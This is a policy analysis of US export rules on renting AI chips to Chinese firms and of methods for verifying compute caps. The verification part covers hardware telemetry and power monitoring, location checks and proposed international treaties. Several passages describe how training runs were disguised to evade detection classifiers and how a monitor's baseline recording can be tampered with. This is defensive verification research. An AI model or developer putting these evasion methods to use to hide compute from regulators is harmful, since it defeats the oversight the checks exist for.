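The first row may be the most awkward for operators. A small data centre can be well under the new limit and still need a licence because of the old control. If BIS treats a majority user like a direct buyer, it will also start from a presumption of denial instead of reviewing the case on its merits. The last row resembles the INF Tech case. If INF Tech used most of those chips in Indonesia, somebody should have obtained a licence for them on BIS's reading, contrary to what lawyers said at the time.

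BIS can argue that chips "for" a company can naturally include chips that someone else buys on its behalf, and that a site built for a single Chinese tenant does almost the same thing for that tenant as a site it owns. This reading also fits the purpose BIS gave for the test in 2023.

But BIS spent the next three years acting as though the question was open. Its May 2025 guidance, for example, treated training for Chinese companies as only a red flag, which would have been odd if the chips already needed a licence. The new rule even describes § 744.24 as a "logical extension" of the existing controls. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable", which seems fair. BIS can reasonably apply its reading to future sales, but punishing a company for a rental in 2024 would mean enforcing a 50% test that BIS hadn't yet published.

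Accepting the invitation to self-report is therefore risky for a company with an old majority tenant. Self-reporting might lead to a lighter penalty, but it would also help BIS establish a violation. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before reporting.

### Does BIS have the power?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale questions whether this authority covers a foreign company renting out computing power, since BIS had advised that this service was not subject to its rules. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the new rule leaves that earlier position partly in place but narrows it considerably.

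BIS has a strong case when a chip is about to leave the factory or the United States. Governments have long blocked exports because of what the buyer will do with the goods, and it makes little difference that the buyer plans to rent them out. The case is harder to make when a chip has been in Kuala Lumpur for two years and the only change is who logs in. BIS then has to argue that the change of user is a change of end use, and therefore a transfer. That reading is reasonable, but it extends "transfer" well beyond the movement of goods.

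The 90-day deadline looks like the weakest part of the rule, because a data centre that has had the same Chinese customer since 2025 hasn't exported anything or changed its use of the chips. WilmerHale note that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition its licence would lift. BIS may not need a good answer to these objections, because it can refuse to let the data centre have new chips, and few operators could stay in business without them.

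Congress could remove most of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under the 2018 Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate hasn't voted on it. If the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the House. BIS's earlier support for the bill weakens its claim that it already has the power, though an agency may also want Congress to settle a point it expects to win anyway.

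### Reactions, and the first deadline

China objected the day after the rule came out. A foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" refers to the rule binding a Malaysian company that deals with a Chinese one. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted but didn't say what they would be, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, notes that the warning came days before a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, where either side could have used the rule in bargaining.

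Chinese academics told the state-run Global Times that the rule would disrupt supply chains and hurt American sales but wouldn't stop China's progress in AI. One of them, Chen Hong, blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" in Washington, in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. State media have an obvious interest in saying so, but BIS's own announcement gives some support to the claim about power struggles. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

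The law firms that advise data centres and chip sellers mostly complain about the work the rule creates. Operators have to track how many chips each group of customers can use across all their linked sites, learn about their customers' customers, and renegotiate contracts that don't let them ask for this information. Katten suggest contract terms that ban restricted use and resale, with rights to audit, suspend and terminate. They also tell lenders to check a data centre's customers before financing it. If lenders follow that advice, operators that can't identify their tenants will find it harder to borrow, so lenders will in effect enforce part of the rule. Katten see some good news for data centres in allied countries, which can go on buying American chips for ordinary customers.

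The rule affected chip factories almost at once, through a separate part that limits how they can clear chips for Chinese designers. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to companies including ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most of the phone chips eventually. The pauses suggest that large suppliers take the rule seriously, but they don't show that the limit on rentals is working.

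Whether the Commerce Department will enforce the limit on rentals is much less certain. The department's critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of having stalled action against chip diversion, and his department must now carry out a rule that other parts of the government wrote. About a week after the rule appeared, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to bring back its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, which ChinaTalk takes as a bad sign. But BIS has already shown some resistance to Chinese demand abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, with nearly as much computing power as China rents in total. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them, according to a House disclosure on 19 November.

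BIS at least knows where to start. Three sites in Johor account for about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and most of the rest is at Oracle's site in Batam. These figures leave out companies that hide their tenants. Leaks through intermediaries will also be harder to stop; one of them, Megaspeed, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. But BIS can ask the operators of the known sites who uses their chips and for what. If they still have large Chinese customers and no licences after 17 February, BIS will have to decide whether to cut off their next chip deliveries.

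## Checking compliance, and proposals for international caps

When BIS asks a data centre in Johor who rents its chips, it must take much of the answer on trust. Rules about models have the same weakness, because they start from a compute figure that the developer calculates itself. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to confirm such a figure or detect an unreported training run.

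That may be tolerable for a transparency law, since a company that lies to its regulator risks a fine and exposure by its own staff. A treaty banning large training runs would give companies and governments much more to gain from lying, so each side would want evidence that didn't depend on the other's word.

### What outsiders can observe

A cloud provider can use the chip-hours in its billing records to calculate an upper limit on a job's computation, because no chip can exceed its peak rate. For Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, that limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider could have ruled out 10²⁶ FLOP from its billing records alone, but couldn't have told whether the run passed 10²⁵. If a developer owns its data centre, an inspector can count the chips and calculate a limit the same way, assuming they ran day and night.

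Network traffic helps show which chips are working together. Chips training one model have to combine their results constantly, while servers answering separate users' requests exchange less data.

Power draw is another clue to whether chips are being used for training or inference. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at once and then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and a meter on the building's supply can detect it. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests keep joining and leaving the queue.

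None of these signals shows what data the developer used or what the finished model can do. They also don't match the EU's count, which includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data and to produce attempts for reinforcement learning, although both are inference. In the earlier invented example of a model slightly above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, those two steps took 10²⁴ of the 1.07 × 10²⁵ total. An observer who measured only the training would get 9.7 × 10²⁴ and wrongly conclude that the model was under the threshold.

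### Experiments on telling training from inference

Early classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but in those tests nobody was trying to fool them. Several groups have since tested classifiers against deliberate evasion.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect hidden training with a classifier that used nine once-a-second readings Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and then improved the classifier, producing 20 families of disguise. To imitate a regulator facing a new disguise, they tested the classifier on each family after leaving that family out of its training data.

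An owner who controls a chip's software might fake those readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) therefore used a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200. It found that the parameter update at the end of each training step leaves a particularly recognisable trace.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe on one H200 but did not need examples of training. The method records permitted activity, such as inference and idling, and flags anything that doesn't resemble it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had suggested this approach, with an inspector reading the code while making the first recording.

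Fitting probes to every chip would be burdensome for a data centre. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to look for the once-a-second rhythm in a whole facility's power supply.

| Study | Conditions | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings; 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy over all runs, some of them disguised | 43–87% on the hardest cases |
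| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one H200; 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Probe on one H200; one small model; 23.4 hours of recordings | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged | The same, for five disguises |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter; five-minute observations | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | The best disguise hid up to 73% of observations, but at least 87% of day-long runs were still caught |

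These are good results, but even a small error rate produces many false alarms when most jobs aren't training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flags about 3% of non-training jobs. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs were training, the classifier would catch 99 of them but also flag about 300 others, so three-quarters of its alarms would be false. The provider could avoid most of these by checking only jobs with enough chip-hours to matter.

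Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. An inspector would have to ignore alarms unless many chips triggered them at once, which is reasonable if the target is a large training run.

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28% to 69%. The one that worked best against the facility meter varied the amount of work in each step. In small tests, the developer needed 93% to 267% more compute with this disguise to get an equally good model. At that rate, a run that would normally take 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 2 to 4 × 10²⁴, and the extra chips or months would give inspectors more chances to notice it.

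The owner may undermine the check based on permitted work by cheating while the inspector is recording. Kimpson showed that 90 seconds of training, slipped into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, could reduce detection of one disguise to zero. The monitor then raised no alarm on permitted work and still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't reveal the tampering. An inspector would need to control what the chip was running during the recording.

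The chips' own readings may be enough to check cloud customers, since a customer who rents a chip doesn't usually control the systems that report those readings. A regulator checking the owner of the data centre needs its own meter or hardware that the owner can't tamper with. None of these studies tested a real cluster of thousands of chips, so a government should try the methods on one before relying on them in a treaty.

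### Records and location checks built into chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 measures. "Near-term" means engineers could build the measure without new fundamental research. The table gives the April 2026 ratings for the measures most relevant to checking compliance.

| Measure | What it would establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Chip-hours per customer at one provider | Deployable now |
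| On-site inspection | Which chips are there and whether anyone has altered them | Deployable now |
| Workload classification | Whether a job is training | Deployable now with cooperative users; near-term against evasion |
| Facility power monitoring | That a site has a large computing load | Deployable now; near-term for identifying AI |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Near-term |
| Location check by signal timing | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; needs research for strong tamper resistance |
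| Operation counter on the chip | How much compute the chip has performed | Needs research |
| Proof of training | That a reported training run really produced the model | Needs research |
| Remote off-switch | Nothing, but it would let an authority stop the chip | Needs research |
| Approval of each run by several governments' cryptographic keys | That all of them agreed to it | Speculative |

An operation counter would directly measure the number of operations performed, which is the main question in a compute law. The H100 already has internal counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software can access them. A regulator would want a protected processor that signs the count with a secret key and erases the key if someone opens the case. The taxonomy cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop this feature, and another four years before enough chips had it.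 If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have the feature by mid-2032 at the earliest.

In proof of training, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters at intervals and records the data used in between. An inspector picks two copies and repeats the training between them to see whether the first leads to the second. Since this exposes the model and the data, one proposal is to do it on a computer that both sides trust.

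A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but it couldn't easily do this to thousands. The taxonomy therefore recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals and records do, rather than hardware that nobody can break. A hidden fault inserted at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect every chip.

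Location checks are much closer to use. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 km away:

300,000 km/s × 0.004 s ÷ 2 = 600 km

A chip that replies quickly enough to a server in Singapore can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the connection may be poor. The taxonomy cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

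A location check would have helped investigators find out whether Megaspeed's chips went on to China. It wouldn't have revealed that INF Tech was renting chips, because those chips stayed in Indonesia.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has considered requiring such checks since May 2025, when members introduced the Chip Security Act. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, and it did not require companies to add location tracking or a remote off-switch. The Commerce Department could accept some existing security practices instead, and could waive parts of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

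The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether the chips have gone somewhere forbidden. It could be a location signal or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the owner could move incriminating chips before a scheduled visit. That seems right, and Commerce could respond by requiring visits at short notice.

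The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since claimed that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The taxonomy rates software location checks as "near-term", which gives his account some support.

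By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, with minimal changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one. Even if it does, the checks will depend on which mechanisms Commerce accepts. The requirement appears not to cover chips that are already abroad and don't change hands.

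### Training spread over many small sites

Most of these methods work best when a developer trains its model on one large cluster, where the chips usually exchange results at every step. Newer training methods let groups of chips train separately for a while before combining their results. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 this way exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which ordinary internet connections can handle.

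*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training that people often confuse: distributed training, in which a developer uses several clusters in different places, and decentralised training, in which members of a community contribute their own chips. A government can order a company with five clusters to stop, but it may have nobody to order if hundreds of volunteers in different countries are running the model together.

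Both versions weaken controls that rely on detecting large clusters. Each site can be too small to attract attention, and each cloud provider sees only part of the job. One analysis showed that training BLOOM, an openly available language model that needed 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could in theory look like 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. Infrequent exchanges also make network traffic a weaker clue.

So far, these runs have been small by frontier standards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports models of up to 10 billion parameters trained across continents. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The 10 billion figure is from 2025 and may well be outdated, since frontier companies and smaller groups kept publishing better methods in 2026.

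Barnett suggests several responses. Governments could limit the total memory of clusters they don't monitor, because each site needs enough memory to train its copy of the model. They could also lower the size at which monitoring begins, ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. Cloud providers could combine their records, which customer checks would also require. This would reveal someone who rents from many providers, but it wouldn't cover small sites that a developer owns.

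Kryś and colleagues point out that export controls keep some of their value even when developers spread training over many sites. Spreading out the chips doesn't reduce the number a developer needs and usually wastes some of their speed, so a country that can't get the chips can't do the training, whether at one site or many.

### Proposals to ban large training runs

No law in force prohibits training a model solely because of how much compute it uses. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of the proposals give numbers, and their lead authors are Ananthi Al Ramiah, Aaron Scher, Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre.

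| Proposal | Banned training | Banned cluster speed | Licensing or monitoring starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | None | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP of post-training | None | 10²² FLOP, or a cluster of 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

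*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, so the 10²⁵ entry is less firm than it looks.

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow training runs larger than the one for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, and would probably stop only the next generation or so of frontier models. A cap of 10²⁴ would have blocked even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which took more than six times that much compute. Under the plan Barnett describes, based on the proposal by Scher and colleagues, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one that large.

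The case for banning the training of a dangerous model, and not just its use, is that training is easier to control. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary disk. If a government orders a company to delete a dangerous model, other governments cannot confirm that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore thinks it is safer never to create such a model. He wants governments to start tracking chips so that they could impose the cap later, but he doesn't ask them to impose it now.

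Al Ramiah and colleagues add that capability tests can find only the dangers someone has thought to test for, while a cap applies before anyone knows what the model can do. This is a fair argument for caution about models larger than any before them. It is weaker support for a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, because researchers already have plenty of models of that size to study. The better defence of a low cap is that methods improve. If efficiency rises threefold a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run two years from now will be as effective as a 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP run today.

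### How a lower cap widens the search

In the proposal by Scher and colleagues, the 16 H100s are the point at which monitoring begins, and larger clusters remain legal. At 40% utilisation, 16 of these chips deliver:

16 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

10²² FLOP ÷ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 160 million seconds, or 5 years

A cluster just too small to require monitoring would need about five years to break the main cap, and its owner would probably give up before then. The limit on post-training is harder to enforce, because the same cluster could reach 10²³ FLOP in six months. In under three weeks, it could complete a run that should be monitored.

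The margin also disappears if small sites work together. A hundred sites with 15 H100s each would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days if splitting the work between them caused no slowdown. In practice it would cause some, but training would have to be about 90 times slower to take five years.

To enforce a cap, inspectors have to find every cluster large enough to exceed it within a reasonable time. The next table sets that time at one year, with 40% utilisation. The data centre counts come from a 2023 estimate that *How to Catch a GPU* cites, and include sites with no AI chips.

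| Cap | H100s that reach it in a year | Approximate power | Data centres at least that large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 80 MW | Fewer than 335 to 1,325 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 8 MW | Slightly more than 335 to 1,325 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 0.8 MW | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.08 MW | More than 10,000 to 30,000 |

Smaller sites are also harder to recognise. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips could belong to a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but their job will be harder if the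 owner is trying to hide the site.

Untraceable chips matter much more under a low cap. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to their owners. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million. If those were all equivalent to H100s, they could form about 12 clusters that could each break a 10²⁷ cap within a year, or 12,500 that could each break a 10²⁴ cap.

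New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. If every new chip went straight from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Even a government that is undecided about a cap therefore has good reason to start a registry early. On these numbers, the major powers could plausibly check compliance with a 10²⁷ cap using methods they already have, as long as they let each other's inspectors in, but a 10²⁴ cap looks unenforceable for now.

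### Objections to a cap, and the replies

Checking compliance would be intrusive, because inspectors would need access to data centres that hold trade secrets, private data and military projects. Under the stricter plans, governments would also track AI researchers and interview them about their work, because a discovery that reduces the compute needed for training would weaken the cap.

Some checks reveal very little information; a power meter, for example, doesn't read customers' data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a scheme in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an unreported run. If the two sides trust none of these methods, they can switch chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but they then can't use those chips.

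Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. That precedent helps with data centres but not much with researchers, because a scientist can leave an idea out of an interview more easily than a state can hide a missile from an inspector on site.

**Concentration of power.** Whoever runs a chip registry or a remote off-switch could use it against political opponents or rival states. Existing AI companies would also gain from a rule that stopped newcomers from catching up. One safeguard would be to require several governments to approve each shutdown, but nobody has worked out a detailed design, and a government that lacks advanced chips may not get a vote. Barnett advises limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and having them rent from large clouds instead. This would make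 inspection easier but concentrate control further. Kryś and colleagues list less concentrated control as a possible benefit of decentralised training. It would be hard to design a strict cap that didn't concentrate power.

**Efficiency gains.** As training becomes more efficient, a fixed cap on compute allows more capable models every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly lower the cap. The panel would do so when a model reached a given score on broad capability tests with less compute than before, and it would include a generous safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

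Each reduction widens the search, because fewer chips are needed to reach the cap. If training efficiency triples every year, keeping a 10²⁴ cap equally strict for two years would mean lowering it to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which nine H100s can reach in a year. Restricting research would slow the efficiency gains, but it brings back the problem of interviewing scientists. A cap is therefore better suited to delaying the problem by a few years than to solving it permanently.

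A country that refused to join an international cap could train the banned models itself. Belfield would let only members import advanced chips, which would exclude any state without an approved system of regulation. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the goods controlled under nuclear export rules have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Barnett thinks an agreement would also need a credible threat of punishment and, in an extreme case, military force.

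The offer of chips would work on most countries, since they can't make their own. It would work least well on China, which is investing heavily in domestic production and already faces American export controls. Stricter controls may speed up that investment. An agreement would therefore need China as a founding member, and the United States would have to accept the same inspections at home that it wanted in China.
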